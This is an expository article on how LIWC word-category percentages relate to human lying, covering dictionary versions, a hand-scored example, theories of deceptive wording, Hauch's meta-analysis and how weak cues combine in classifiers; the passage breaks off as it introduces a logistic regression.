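# Word categories as signs of lying: how LIWC features correlate with deception and lead classifiers into error

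## How a statement becomes a list of word-category percentages

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a computer program that compares each word in a text with a fixed dictionary. It then reports what percentage of the words fall into each of roughly a hundred categories, including pronouns, articles, words about the future and words for emotions. James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Martha Francis developed the first version in the early 1990s for research on how people disclose personal experiences. Psychologists and computer scientists have since used it to study many other questions, including whether word choice reveals that a person is lying.

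Some word categories appear at slightly different rates in lies and in honest statements, and a computer model can learn the differences from examples. But it can misjudge someone new, because an honest person may write like the liars in the examples, or a liar like the honest people. How often that happens depends partly on what the program counts and partly on how the people who collected the examples defined a lie.

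### Lies, labels and human judges

A deceptive statement is one meant to make someone believe what its author thinks is false. A man who tells a visitor that a museum is closed, believing it is open, to keep the visitor at home, has lied even if the museum shut early that day. If he had simply misread the opening hours, he would have made a mistake. Fact-checkers compare claims with outside evidence, which is unavailable for most everyday lies. *Explainable Verbal Deception Detection using Transformers* (Ilias, Soldner and Kleinberg, 2022) gives the example of someone who falsely claims to have watched a movie at home last weekend. Outside records are unlikely to settle whether the claim is true, so any judgment has to rely on its wording.

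To study wording, researchers need statements labelled "truthful" or "deceptive" and a reason to trust the labels, called the ground truth. It can be a court verdict, a staged event or a random assignment. Random assignment fixed the labels of the statements that Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere collected and Ilias and colleagues used. Some participants described something they really planned to do in the coming week, and others, picked at random, described a plan that was not theirs. Ground truth is often weaker than this. In *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gathered 41 public datasets with a total of 387,995 statements. In 22 of the datasets, an experiment fixed the labels, but nobody could check individual statements against outside evidence. Only seven allow a check of every statement. In another eleven, the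 creators inferred the labels, using strong external indicators in eight and weak proxies or personal judgment in three.

Borgese and colleagues note that, across decades of research, people relying on intuition have judged such statements only slightly better than chance. In *Lying Words*, an early comparison of human judges with word counts, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues had 200 students argue once for their real view on abortion and once for the opposite view. Seven to nine judges evaluated each of the 400 transcripts, and the majority verdict was right 52% of the time. Accuracy was this low because the judges accepted 71% of the lies, almost as many as the 74% of truthful statements they accepted. Readers of the weekend and holiday plans did no better. Ilias and colleagues report that they were right 50.15% of the time, recognizing 78% of the honest plans but only 24% of the invented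 ones. An equation built from LIWC categories classified 67% of the abortion statements correctly, and results like this made counting words look worthwhile.

Such an equation is a simple classifier, a model trained on labelled statements to label new ones. Its errors are either false positives, which are truthful statements classified as deceptive, or false negatives, which are deceptive statements classified as truthful. Newman and colleagues reverse these terms because they treat truth as the thing to detect. Ilias and colleagues worry more about false positives because they label honest people as liars.

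A classifier can also label statements correctly by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason other than lying and so fails when the data change. In *Data Quality and Linguistic Cues for Domain-independent Deception Detection*, Hanks and Verma examined a collection of fake and genuine news in which "2016", "hillary" and "clinton" were among the most common words in the fake articles. In their email collection, the legitimate messages resembled office correspondence and the fraudulent ones resembled notices from technical support. A model could do well on either collection by recognizing an election year or a type of email, without learning anything about deceit.

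### Looking up each word

The procedure itself is simple enough to carry out with a pencil. Pennebaker, Francis and Booth (2001), in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, describe it in the manual for the program's second version, and it has changed little since. LIWC takes one word of the text at a time and searches the dictionary for a match. If it finds one, it adds one to every category that lists the word. If it finds none, the word still counts toward the length of the text. At the end it divides:

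category rate = 100 × (words in the text that the category lists) ÷ (all words in the text)

Some dictionary entries are stems followed by an asterisk. The entry "hungr\*" matches "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest", and each counts toward the eating category.

A word usually counts toward several categories because the categories nest. In the 2015 dictionary, "cried" belongs to sadness, negative emotion, affect (all emotion words together), verbs and past focus. "She" counts as a third-person singular pronoun, a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a social word. The percentages thus add up to far more than 100. Percentages for overlapping categories also rise and fall together, so if a study reports that liars use more personal pronouns and also more pronouns, the two results largely count the same words twice.

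Recent versions also report punctuation marks as a percentage of the number of words, along with four composite scores for analytical thinking, clout (a measure of confidence and standing), authenticity and emotional tone. Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015) built each score from their own laboratory's findings and converted it to a percentile against a large comparison sample. In *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*, they call these scores the program's only non-transparent outputs, and nobody can recompute them by hand from the word lists. The authenticity score comes from the deception research of Newman and colleagues, so anyone who trains a lie classifier on all 93 LIWC2015 outputs, as Kleinberg and Verschuere did for one of their models, is including an older profile of lying among the inputs.

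### Three dictionaries under one name

LIWC's word lists have changed a good deal between versions, though studies of lying cite "LIWC" as if it were one instrument. The 2001 dictionary held 2,300 words and stems, and the program reported 74 variables. The dictionary's future category was a list of 14 future-tense verbs such as "will", "might" and "shall". The program treated exclamation marks only as the ends of sentences and had no category for them, so no study that used this version could have found that liars use them more often.

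The 2015 dictionary was new rather than an update, with almost 6,400 entries, including some emoticons and internet slang. Its makers replaced the three verb tenses with past focus, present focus and future focus. Future focus has 97 entries, including adverbs such as "soon" as well as verbs. The makers also added the four summary scores. The 2007 version already had separate counts for exclamation marks and other punctuation. The 2015 dictionary no longer has a category for "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without", which Newman and colleagues had used as a sign of honesty. The nearest successor is differentiation, which also includes words such as "hasn't" and "else".

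To see how much revisions to the dictionary affect results, Pennebaker and colleagues ran the 2007 and 2015 versions on the same texts and correlated the scores. The correlation was 1.00 for first-person singular pronouns and 0.99 for articles, but 0.63 for the future category. Researchers can therefore compare a pronoun finding from 2003 with one from 2022 fairly safely, but findings about the future category may be based on different sets of words.

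In LIWC-22, the current version, Hanks and Verma count more than 110 categories, over 20 of them new. The list for affiliation, with words such as "together" and "community", grew from 248 entries to more than 350. The list for cognitive processes grew from 797 to over 1,000, according to *How It Works*, a short guide on LIWC's website.

### A plan scored by hand

Take an invented statement of 46 words, about the length of what people type when a form asks them for their plans:

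> On Saturday my sister will come over, cook the rice she bought at the market and see a movie with me. She lives an hour from the city and is happy in my kitchen. It is nice to have her here for a day or two!

The table shows the statement's scores in the 2015 categories, based on the example words that Pennebaker and colleagues print for each. The software's full lists might match another word. The last column gives the average Pennebaker and colleagues report across six kinds of text: blogs, emotional essays, novels, conversations, newspaper articles and tweets. The average for exclamation marks excludes conversations.

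| Category | Words counted | Count | Share of 46 words | Average over six kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pronouns | my, she, me, she, my, it, her | 7 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Personal pronouns | the same without "it" | 6 | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Third-person singular | she, she, her | 3 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Articles | the, the, a, an, the, a | 6 | 13.0% | 6.5% |
| Future focus | will | 1 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
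| Leisure | cook, movie | 2 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Positive emotion | happy, nice | 2 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Exclamation marks | ! | 1 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

This writer uses twice the average share of articles and three times the average share of leisure words, but neither figure is strong evidence about the writer. Two leisure words are enough to produce the second figure, and the writer used them because the question was about free time. The averages are also an unreliable baseline because they combine kinds of text that differ widely. The rate of exclamation marks is 3.21% on Twitter and 0.02% in the *New York Times*, while articles make up 9.1% of the words in the newspaper and 4.3% in conversation. The percentages also depend on the dictionary. In the 2001 version, the home category was part of leisure, so "kitchen" would have counted as a leisure word too.

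The future category shows the noise best. One "will" in 46 words is 2.2%. The average rate of future-tense verbs across the five experiments of Newman and colleagues was 1.87%, so this plan appears slightly more focused on the future than usual. If the writer had put "is coming over" instead, the meaning would be the same but the score would be zero. A second "will" would raise the score from 2.2% to 4.3%, and a text of this length cannot score anything between these values.

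Suppose a writer's long-run rate of future verbs is exactly 1.87% and each word has the same independent chance of being one. The expected number in a 46-word statement is 46 × 0.0187, or 0.86. The chance of none is 0.9813 to the 46th power, or about 42%, and the measured rate is then zero. There is a 37% chance of exactly one and a 21% chance of two or more, which makes the measured rate more than twice the writer's true rate. The standard deviation of the measured rate is 2.0 percentage points, more than the rate itself. It falls to 0.4 points for a text of 1,000 words and 0.14 for 10,000 words. Real words cluster by topic rather than occurring independently, so the true noise is probably somewhat larger.

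Collections of real texts show the same spread. Across the 4,578 files behind the 2001 manual, Pennebaker and colleagues report a mean of 1.2% for future verbs and a standard deviation of 1.6. Topic accounts for part of this spread. Essays on neutral subjects, such as plans for the day, averaged 1.7%, compared with 1.0% for essays on emotional experiences.

The guide on LIWC's website advises some skepticism toward any text under 25 to 50 words, and Pennebaker and colleagues left texts under 25 words out of their own statistics. Deception researchers have not always been able to exclude short texts. Hanks and Verma's LIWC-based classifier did worst on two collections, political statements averaging under 18 words and product reviews averaging about 70. They suspect text length as a cause, though it may not be the only one.

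### What a count leaves out

Length cures random noise. It does less for errors of meaning, which arise because the program takes words one at a time.

LIWC counts an emotion word the same way whether or not it is negated. "I am not happy about it" adds one to positive emotion, and the "not" is counted separately under negations. Newman and colleagues defend this by citing earlier research by Pennebaker's group, which they write points to a higher risk of later depression in people who call themselves "not sad" than in people who call themselves "happy". On this view, the word shows what is on someone's mind even when it is negated. That is a fair argument if the aim is to measure preoccupation, but a much weaker one if the aim is to measure feeling, and a high score for positive emotion is easily read as a measure of feeling. The argument also doesn't cover irony, such as "How nice, another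 rail strike", which adds to positive emotion too.

The dictionary can also miscount words with two senses. It counts "will" as a future word in "My grandmother's will is with the solicitor." The 2001 program converts everything to lower case, so it also counts the name Will as a future word. The program can just as easily miss a reference to the future. "I'm meeting my sister on Saturday" adds nothing to the future category because it puts the plan in the present tense, as English speakers often do.

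The 2001 manual describes a few fixes for ambiguous words of this kind. The program counts "kind" as a tentative word if "of" follows it, as in "he is kind of smart", and otherwise as an emotion word. It counts "like" as an emotion word only after certain words, such as a pronoun. For other ambiguities, Pennebaker and colleagues ask the user to clean the text beforehand. If the periods are missing, the program counts "a.m." as the verb "am" and "U.S." as the pronoun "us". Most misspelled words are not in the dictionary, so the program does not count them in any category. Cleaning by hand is feasible for sixty interviews but much less so for a hundred thousand reviews.

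Pronouns raise a different problem, because the count can be correct and the interpretation may still be wrong. In "My brother said, 'I lost my keys and I need a lift'", the program counts two "I"s and two "my"s, but only the first "my" refers to the author. Researchers who treat first-person pronouns as a sign that people take responsibility for what they say have to assume that such passages are rare, or at least equally common among liars and truth-tellers, and they can't check this with LIWC.

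LIWC's developers generally answer such complaints by saying that the errors average out. LIWC's guide calls the program "a relatively crude instrument" and gives the word "mad" as an example. Most people who write "mad" are angry, but "he's mad for her" expresses joy. The developers argue that a joyful writer will also use several other positive words and few angry ones, so the one miscounted word has little effect on the scores. This is convincing for a long diary, but the 46-word plan contains only two emotion words, and one mistake would change the score by 2.2 points. Averaging also removes only errors unrelated to the label. If the honest half of a dataset contains more reported speech than the dishonest half, a larger sample makes the resulting false difference in "I" more stable.

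The earliest test of LIWC's accuracy compared it with human readers. In 1996 Pennebaker and Francis had 72 first-year students write on three days. About half wrote about their feelings about coming to college, and the rest described an object or event without emotion. Four judges rated the essays. Across all the essays, LIWC's count of negative emotion words correlated 0.75 with the judges' ratings, and its count of positive ones 0.63. The design raised these correlations, because emotional essays and unemotional descriptions are easy to tell apart. Within each group of essays, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.33. For past-tense verbs, which need little interpretation, the correlation was 0.75 both across all the essays and within the groups. Lie classifiers nearly always have to make the harder comparison, between people writing about the same sort of thing.

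The usual reliability figures don't measure how often LIWC misreads a word. Pennebaker and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from questionnaire research that is high when people who use one word in a category tend to use the others. After a correction for how unevenly people use individual words, it is 0.86 for leisure, 0.81 for first-person singular pronouns, 0.68 for future focus, 0.64 for positive emotion and 0.23 for articles. They argue that alpha has to be lower for text than for questionnaires, because someone who has made a point once seldom makes it again in the next sentence. That seems right, since alpha is low for articles even though "a", "an" and "the" clearly belong together. But alpha would be just as high if half the matches in a category were misreadings, provided they occurred in the same texts.

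Someone has to read the sentences to find the words LIWC has miscoded. In *Is LIWC reliable efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked by hand how LIWC-22 had coded a selection of categories in posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum. The lowest precision, the share of the program's matches that belonged in the category, was 49.6%. The lowest recall, the share of the words belonging in the category that the program found, was 41.7%. The sample is small and unusual, and accuracy should be higher for pronouns and articles because so few of them are ambiguous. But in categories that depend on meaning, a match can be about as likely to be wrong as right.

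A classifier trained on LIWC output cannot correct these errors because, as Hanks and Verma point out, it receives only the percentages and never the text. It gets the same 2.2% whether "will" is the noun in "grandmother's will" or the verb in "will come over on Saturday".

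## What pronouns, emotion words and tense are supposed to reveal

The percentage of pronouns or future words can help a classifier detect lies only if lying changes that percentage. Psychologists have proposed four main reasons why it might: liars may distance themselves from what they say, feel guilty or tense, have too much to think about at once, or have no real memory to describe. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015) turned these ideas into predictions about individual word categories and tested them on the computer-based studies available in early 2012. Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues published the same analysis in a journal as *Are computers effective lie detectors?*

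### Four accounts of how lying changes wording

The distancing account owes much to the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, whose 2003 review *Cues to Deception* pooled studies of how liars speak and behave. They argue that people commit less firmly to a false claim than to a true one, because they have scruples about it or are less personally invested in it. If this distance shows in language, liars should use "I", "me" and "my" less and "you", "he" and "they" more. They should also use more passive verbs and more phrases such as "everybody does this". Drawing on memory research, Hauch adds that people organize memories of their lives around themselves, so an honest report of an experience tends to center on the narrator.

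The prediction is firmer for "I" than for "we", because speakers can use "we" to express pride or spread blame whether or not they are honest. In 1976 Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that students tended to say "we won" after their college football team's victories and "they lost" after its defeats.

People describing an important event sometimes slip into the present tense at the crucial moment ("and then he turns round and looks at me"), as if they were reliving it. Hauch therefore expects more present-tense verbs in true accounts and more past-tense verbs in false ones. But the present tense can also be vaguer. "I go to church on Sunday" describes a habit, whereas "I went to church on Sunday" describes an event. Counting present-tense verbs does not separate habits from relived moments.

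On the second account, liars' feelings affect their choice of words. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that liars may feel guilty and afraid of getting caught. Those feelings should produce more negative emotion words, such as "hate" and "worthless", and more negations, because people who deny something say "no" and "never". The weak point is the assumption that the feelings will show in the words. Someone who feels guilty about inventing a pleasant holiday still has to describe a pleasant holiday. Ekman also noted that some liars enjoy fooling people, but Hauch leaves this "duping delight" aside because nobody has shown how it affects wording.

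According to the cognitive load account, lying takes more effort than telling the truth. Liars have to invent a story, hold back the truth, remember what they have already said and watch how the listener reacts. Honest people do some of this too, but they can recall events instead of inventing them. Because working memory is limited, lies should be shorter and simpler, with less varied vocabulary and fewer exclusive words such as "but", "except" and "without". To say "everyone came except my brother", a speaker has to keep in mind both a group and the person outside it. Newman and colleagues added that plain actions are easier to string together than false evaluations, so liars should use more motion verbs such as "walk" and "go".

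The fourth account, reality monitoring, began as Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's 1981 theory of how people tell their memories of real events from memories of things they only imagined. Memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the reasoning that produced them. Deception researchers applied the theory to other people's statements, since a liar has only imagined the event. They expect lies to contain fewer words for seeing, hearing, touching, space and time.

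That premise fits complete inventions better than other lies. Someone who passes off last year's holiday as last week's can offer plenty of real sensory detail. In *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies*, Vrij and Leal (2026) had 145 participants follow a person who met two others along the way, and told some of them to leave one or both meetings out of their later accounts. They compared only the parts of the story that everyone could tell truthfully, and the liars still gave more common-knowledge details, which are general remarks such as "eventually we got to the park". Reality monitoring cannot explain this, because the liars had experienced everything they described. Vrij and Leal attribute it to liars' wish to keep their stories simple. Statements about plans raise the opposite problem, because neither liars nor truth tellers have experienced the events yet.

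### Where the accounts conflict

The predictions conflict most clearly over words about thinking, such as "know", "think" and "because". Under reality monitoring, lies should contain more of them because inventing an event takes reasoning, which leaves these words in the account. Hauch predicts fewer, because truthful people who search their memory often describe the search, as in "It must have been a Tuesday, because I remember thinking the shop would be shut." Earlier evidence had not settled the question, as 14 of the 19 studies that Aldert Vrij reviewed in 2008 found no difference between lies and truthful accounts.

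Researchers also disagree about motion verbs. Newman and colleagues expect liars to use more of them because simple actions are easy to invent. Hauch, following reality monitoring, treats them as descriptive detail and expects liars to use fewer. Negations should be more common in lies if liars are defensive, but Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues expect them to be rarer, because a liar who says what did *not* happen risks a contradiction later. An overburdened liar should make more typing errors, but one who worries about seeming credible may reread the text and correct them.

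*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) traces most proposed cues to two tendencies, trying to persuade and lacking first-hand knowledge, which can affect pronoun use in opposite ways. Someone faking a hotel review might avoid "I" because they have nothing personal to report, or use it constantly to sound like a guest. Five studies in the review reported heavy use of first-person pronouns as a sign of deception, and four reported light use. Gröndahl and Asokan also think that emotional wording in lies comes more from attempts to persuade than from stress. If so, a fake rave review should be full of happy words, which we would have no reason to expect if the emotional wording came from guilt.

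With this many accounts, one of them can explain almost any difference between liars and truth-tellers after the fact. A fair test has to predict the direction of the difference in advance. Hauch predicted the directions before pooling the results, although the studies were already finished.

### How Hauch pooled the studies

The search began with 948 articles and ended with 44 data sets containing 11,680 statements by 3,780 people. Missing statistics were the most common reason for dropping a study at the last stage. More than half of the data sets came from studies that used LIWC, and all but four were in English. Researchers had given similar measures different names ("unique words", "lexical diversity"), so Hauch merged 202 measures into 79, of which 50 related to one of the theoretical questions.

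For each category in each data set, Hauch calculated Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ (average rate in truths − average rate in lies) ÷ common standard deviation

The pooled value is an average in which precise estimates count for more:

pooled g = sum of (g ÷ variance of g) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ variance of g)

One data set contained 3,162 statements and would have dominated any average that included it. Hauch therefore weighted each of the six largest data sets as if it contained 500 statements. Hauch also removed outliers for many categories, but never more than 15% of the values.

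This method assumes that every study estimates the same true difference. The I² statistic, the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance, shows how well that assumption holds. It is 26% for exclusive words, which is tolerable, but 87% for word count, 92% for first-person singular pronouns and 93% for anger words. When I² is that high, the pooled figure averages situations that have little in common, and its margin of error is too narrow.

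The table gives the main results from Hauch. "Neither" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Category | Account | Expected more in | Found more in | Size | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I") | Distancing | truths | neither | 0.06 | 22 |
| All first-person pronouns | Distancing | truths | truths | 0.14 | 22 |
| Second-person pronouns | Distancing | lies | lies | 0.10 | 21 |
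| Third-person pronouns | Distancing | lies | lies | 0.10 | 26 |
| Past tense | Distancing | lies | neither | 0.06 | 16 |
| Present tense | Distancing | truths | neither | 0.01 | 16 |
| Negative emotion, general list | Guilt or tension | lies | lies | 0.18 | 24 |
| Anger | Guilt or tension | lies | lies | 0.27 | 12 |
| Anxiety | Guilt or tension | lies | neither | 0.07 | 11 |
| Negations | Guilt or tension | lies | lies | 0.15 | 20 |
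| Word count | Cognitive load | truths | truths | 0.24 | 42 |
| Exclusive words | Cognitive load | truths | truths | 0.24 | 18 |
| Sensory words, general list | Reality monitoring | truths | truths | 0.06 | 27 |
| Hearing | Reality monitoring | truths | truths | 0.17 | 11 |
| Space | Reality monitoring | truths | neither | 0.04 | 22 |
| Time | Reality monitoring | truths | neither | 0.03 | 23 |
| Motion verbs | Reality monitoring | truths | lies | 0.09 | 16 |
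| Cognitive processes | Memory search | truths | truths | 0.09 | 18 |
| Future tense | None | – | lies | 0.10 | 14 |
| Leisure | None | – | lies | 0.12 | 10 |
| Eating | None | – | truths | 0.12 | 7 |
| Articles | None | – | neither | 0.02 | 12 |

### How the accounts fared

Hauch and colleagues predicted a direction for 47 word categories, some of them subcategories of others. Fifteen came out as predicted, three differed significantly in the opposite direction, and 29 showed no clear difference. The researchers nevertheless summarize the results as support for greater cognitive load, more negative emotion and more distancing in liars.

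Predictions based on cognitive load were the best supported. Lies had fewer words, fewer exclusive words and a narrower range of content words. The last difference, 0.48 across seven data sets, was the largest effect in line with any of the predictions. In the nine data sets that recorded the number of sentences, however, liars used more. Gröndahl and Asokan had thought exclusive words such as "but" and "except" too abstract to signal lying across different kinds of text. The pooled figure for exclusive words is evidence against this, since the studies agree fairly well, but it isn't wholly independent evidence. Hauch notes that seven of the 44 data sets included only significant results, and five of those seven are the experiments in which Newman and colleagues first drew attention to exclusive words.

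On its own, "I" was slightly more common in lies, and "we" showed no clear difference, so the distancing result for all first-person pronouns (0.14) does not show that liars avoid "I". The totals come from a partly different set of studies than the separate figures for "I" and "we". Hauch also left out one study of children in which the false reports contained far more first-person pronouns than the true ones (1.63).

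Anger words were more common in lies, but anxiety and sadness words were not. This fits poorly with explanations based on guilt and fear, which should appear first in anxiety words. Hauch suggests that liars may feel angry rather than anxious. The difference for anger words also varied widely between studies, from 1.32 toward lies to 0.38 toward truths.

Reality monitoring did poorly, possibly because of the word lists. Vrij and Leal cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Yurena Gancedo and colleagues in which truth-tellers gave more perceptual and contextual details than liars. Word counts of the same details show almost no difference. A program with "up" in its list of space words counts "I gave up" as a reference to place, and it cannot detect whether a story's timeline is coherent. LIWC did little better on real interrogations. *The language of high stakes truths and lies* examines 52 interrogations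 of people who had committed sexually motivated homicides and uses physical evidence to establish which statements were true. True statements contained more spatial and motion words than false ones, but the rates of perceptual, emotional and cognitive words did not differ.

Impressions and word counts also differ on uncertainty. Across ten studies reviewed by DePaulo and colleagues, observers found liars more uncertain than truth-tellers (effect size 0.30). In Hauch's data, certainty words such as "always" were about equally common in lies and truths, and tentative words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common in truths (0.13). One possible reason is that honest people admit the limits of their memory. DePaulo and colleagues found that liars did this less often (0.42), though that result comes from only five studies.

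The results for words about thinking fit the memory-search prediction better than the reality-monitoring one. Truth-tellers used slightly more words for cognitive processes, and more insight words such as "think" and "know" (0.13).

### When the direction reverses

Hauch also looked for moderators, features of a study that change the size or direction of an effect. Liars used more first-person singular pronouns than truth-tellers when talking about neutral events (0.25), but fewer when the events were negative (0.27). Hauch's explanation is that negative events often involve wrongdoing, and liars would rather share the blame by saying "we" than take it alone by saying "I". The pooled value near zero is therefore an average of two opposite effects, and a rule that treats a low rate of "I" as suspicious would tend to flag truth-tellers when the topic is neutral.

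The direction also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. Lies contained fewer uses of "I" when the same people both lied and told the truth (0.28), but many more when studies compared different people (0.70). Published studies found fewer in lies (0.19) and unpublished ones found more (0.29), as one would expect if results that fit the distancing account were easier to publish. Hauch considers publication bias an unlikely threat because the effects were larger in the unpublished studies for seven of the twelve categories that differed by publication status. But this comparison of effect sizes doesn't address the difference in direction for "I".

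Other categories shift as well:

- Liars wrote more words than truth-tellers when they communicated by computer (0.41), but used fewer in face-to-face exchanges (0.69).
- Highly motivated liars used fewer sensory words than truth-tellers (0.25), while unmotivated liars used more (0.29).
- Negations were much more common in handwritten lies (0.60), but typed lies showed no clear difference. Of the 41 datasets that Borgese and colleagues collected, 31 consist of typed text.

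These comparisons are less solid than the main results. Hauch tested six moderators on up to 25 categories and printed only the significant findings, some of which would appear by chance alone. The moderators also overlap. Negative emotion words, for example, were far more common in lies when motivation was high (1.03) and when people spoke face to face (0.79). Two of the data sets from real cases combine high motivation, personal interaction and a negative topic, so it is hard to tell which of the three matters.

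### How small the differences are

The average of all 1,093 effects was almost zero (0.01 toward lies) because differences in opposite directions canceled out. Hauch also averaged the sizes of the effects, ignoring their direction, and got 0.26. This is the most the average could have been if every difference had gone the way the theories predicted. For comparison, the average effect in social psychology is 0.43.

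Even 0.26 is generous, because random error also has a size. In a study with 103 statements, the median here, split evenly between liars and truth-tellers, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.16 even if the two groups wrote identically. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert 0.26 into an accuracy with the formula

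accuracy = Φ(g ÷ 2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The result is 55.2% for a single cue, with guessing at 50%. For third-person pronouns, at 0.10, the same formula gives 52%.

*Lessons From Pinocchio*, which combines data from earlier studies with computer simulations, argues that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many cues to deception. Hauch's answer to whether computers are effective lie detectors is "rather skeptical at this time".

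Many more studies have appeared since Hauch's search ended. Markowitz reviewed research from 2005 to 2025 in a 2026 paper, and Loconte and colleagues synthesized 289 reports spanning 25 years. Loconte's team pooled the accuracy of whole models, which averaged 74.4%, rather than the rates of single categories, so their work does not replace Hauch's table. Gröndahl and Asokan concluded from their review that there is no evidence of a stylistic trace of deception that holds across topics.

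### Categories with little theory behind them

None of the four accounts gives a reason why liars should use more or fewer articles, and Hauch found no difference. A difference in either direction would be easy to explain. Articles come before nouns, so a low rate might mean that a story contains few concrete things, as reality monitoring would suggest, but a high rate could reflect the simple, concrete sentences of an overburdened liar.

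The 79 measures do not include exclamation marks. The closest measure is the number of punctuation marks per sentence, which did not differ clearly between lies and truths. Exclamation marks could also be explained as a sign of either truth or lying, since they can express real excitement or an effort to sound excited.

The use of future-tense, leisure and eating words did differ between lies and truthful statements, but there was no prediction to test. The first two results each have one outlying data set. Including it raises the future-tense difference from 0.10 to 0.24 and lowers the leisure difference from 0.12 to 0.05, which is no longer significant. How often people use leisure and eating words also depends heavily on what they are talking about.

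Many classifiers use such categories anyway. Among models built on countable features like LIWC's, Loconte and colleagues found that 47% used features drawn from theory or earlier research and 35% used features selected from the data alone; the rest could not be classified for lack of information. A data-driven model will use articles or exclamation marks whenever they help separate the statements labelled truthful from those labelled deceptive in its training data, whatever the reason.

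## From weak correlations to a verdict

The simplest classifiers give each category a weight and add up the results. A category can contribute more when liars and truth-tellers differ more in how much they use it. Researchers report this difference as a correlation or in standard deviations. Either figure can be converted into the share of statements the category alone would classify correctly.

### What one category is worth

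The point-biserial correlation, r, is an ordinary correlation in which one of the variables has only two values. If truthful statements count as 1 and deceptive ones as 0, then

r = (average rate in truths − average rate in lies) ÷ (standard deviation of all rates) × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of truthful statements in the data. A positive r means that truth-tellers use the category more. Cohen's d, which is nearly the same as Hauch's *g*, leaves out the last factor and uses the spread within the two groups.

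When half the statements are lies, the conversion is

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

For unequal groups, 1 ÷ √(p × (1 − p)) replaces the 2. Metsämuuronen (2026), in *General formulae for transforming Pearson’s r to the scale of Cohen’s d*, shows that an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.52 if the groups are equal, but to 1.18 if one of them makes up only 5% of the data. Conversely, a category with a d of 0.24 has an r of 0.12 in a balanced dataset and 0.05 in one where 5% of the statements are lies, even if liars write the same way in both.

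The formula Φ(d/2), which Loconte and colleagues used to turn a difference d into an accuracy, assumes that the rates in each group follow a bell curve of the same width and that the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d/2 standard deviations from the cutoff, so the share of each group on the correct side is Φ(d/2). Hauch found a difference of 0.24 for exclusive words, which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.12), or 54.8%. Out of 100 honest statements and 100 lies, a classifier using only this category would label about 55 of each correctly and mislabel about 45 honest statements as lies, compared with 50 by guessing.

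Rates in short texts do not follow a bell curve, because so many are zero, but the formula is still fairly accurate. Suppose that honest people use future verbs at a rate of 1.87% and liars at 2.07%. In statements of 46 words, that difference is a d of 0.10. The best available rule is to call a statement a lie if it contains any future verb. This rule catches 62% of the lies but also flags 58% of the honest statements. Overall accuracy is 52%, the same as Φ(0.05), though most of the mistakes are now honest statements judged to be lies.

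### Adding categories together

Several weak categories can do better than one. If they vary independently within each group, their distances combine like the sides of a right triangle:

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

If five independent categories each differ between lies and truthful statements by 0.26 standard deviations, the average in Hauch's analysis, their combined distance is 0.58 standard deviations and the accuracy is 61%. Ten such categories give a distance of 0.82 and an accuracy of 66%, so the second five add less than the first five.

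LIWC categories are rarely independent, because many of them count the same words. If k categories all differ by d in the same direction and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the combined distance is

D = d × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

With a ρ of 0.5, five categories of 0.26 each give a combined distance of 0.34 and an accuracy of 57%. Ten give a distance of 0.35 and the same accuracy, and adding more categories of this kind cannot raise the distance above 0.37.

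A correlation between categories can sometimes help a classifier. Suppose liars and truth-tellers use articles equally often, but people who use many articles also tend to use many exclusive words. The classifier can then use the article rate to remove some of the irrelevant variation in exclusive words. With a correlation of 0.5, adding articles raises the distance between the two groups from 0.26 to 0.30. The classifier gives articles a weight even though both groups use them equally, so a category's weight is poor evidence of whether liars use it more or less than truth-tellers.

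*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) pooled 144 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from at least two cues, including speech content, voice and visible behavior. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with lying, compared with 0.43 for the best single cue. Both figures overstate how well the cues would work in practice, because the researchers chose the weights, or the best cue, already knowing who had lied. Hartwig and Bond estimate that the correlation for combined cues would fall to 0.42 on new statements, equivalent to a d of 0.93 and an accuracy of 67.86%. That accuracy is somewhat below the 74.4% average that Loconte and colleagues report for automated classifiers.

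Reaching a distance of 0.93 would take 13 independent cues of 0.26 each. But Hartwig and Bond found no relationship between accuracy and the number of cues, which ranged from 2 to 255. One would expect this if most additional cues repeat information the others already provide.

### Five experiments and one equation

*Lying Words*, the 2003 study by Newman and colleagues, contains the first classifier built on LIWC. The study uses 568 texts from 287 students in five experiments. Three of the experiments supplied the abortion statements described earlier, which students made on video, at a keyboard or by hand at home. In the fourth, 27 students talked on video about people they liked and disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the fifth, 60 students spent a few minutes in a cluttered room, and half of them were told to take a dollar bill from a book. An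 interrogator then accused all 60 of theft, and they all denied it.

The researchers wanted a profile of lying that did not depend on the topic, so they dropped LIWC's content categories, such as death and religion. They also dropped rare categories and those that a transcriber could influence, such as "uh" and "umm". This left 29 of the program's 72 variables. They then standardized each rate within its experiment:

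z = (rate in the statement − average rate in the experiment) ÷ (standard deviation in the experiment)

A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above that experiment's average, which makes spoken statements comparable with handwritten ones. The drawback is that the user can't score a statement without a batch of similar ones to calculate the average.

The classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

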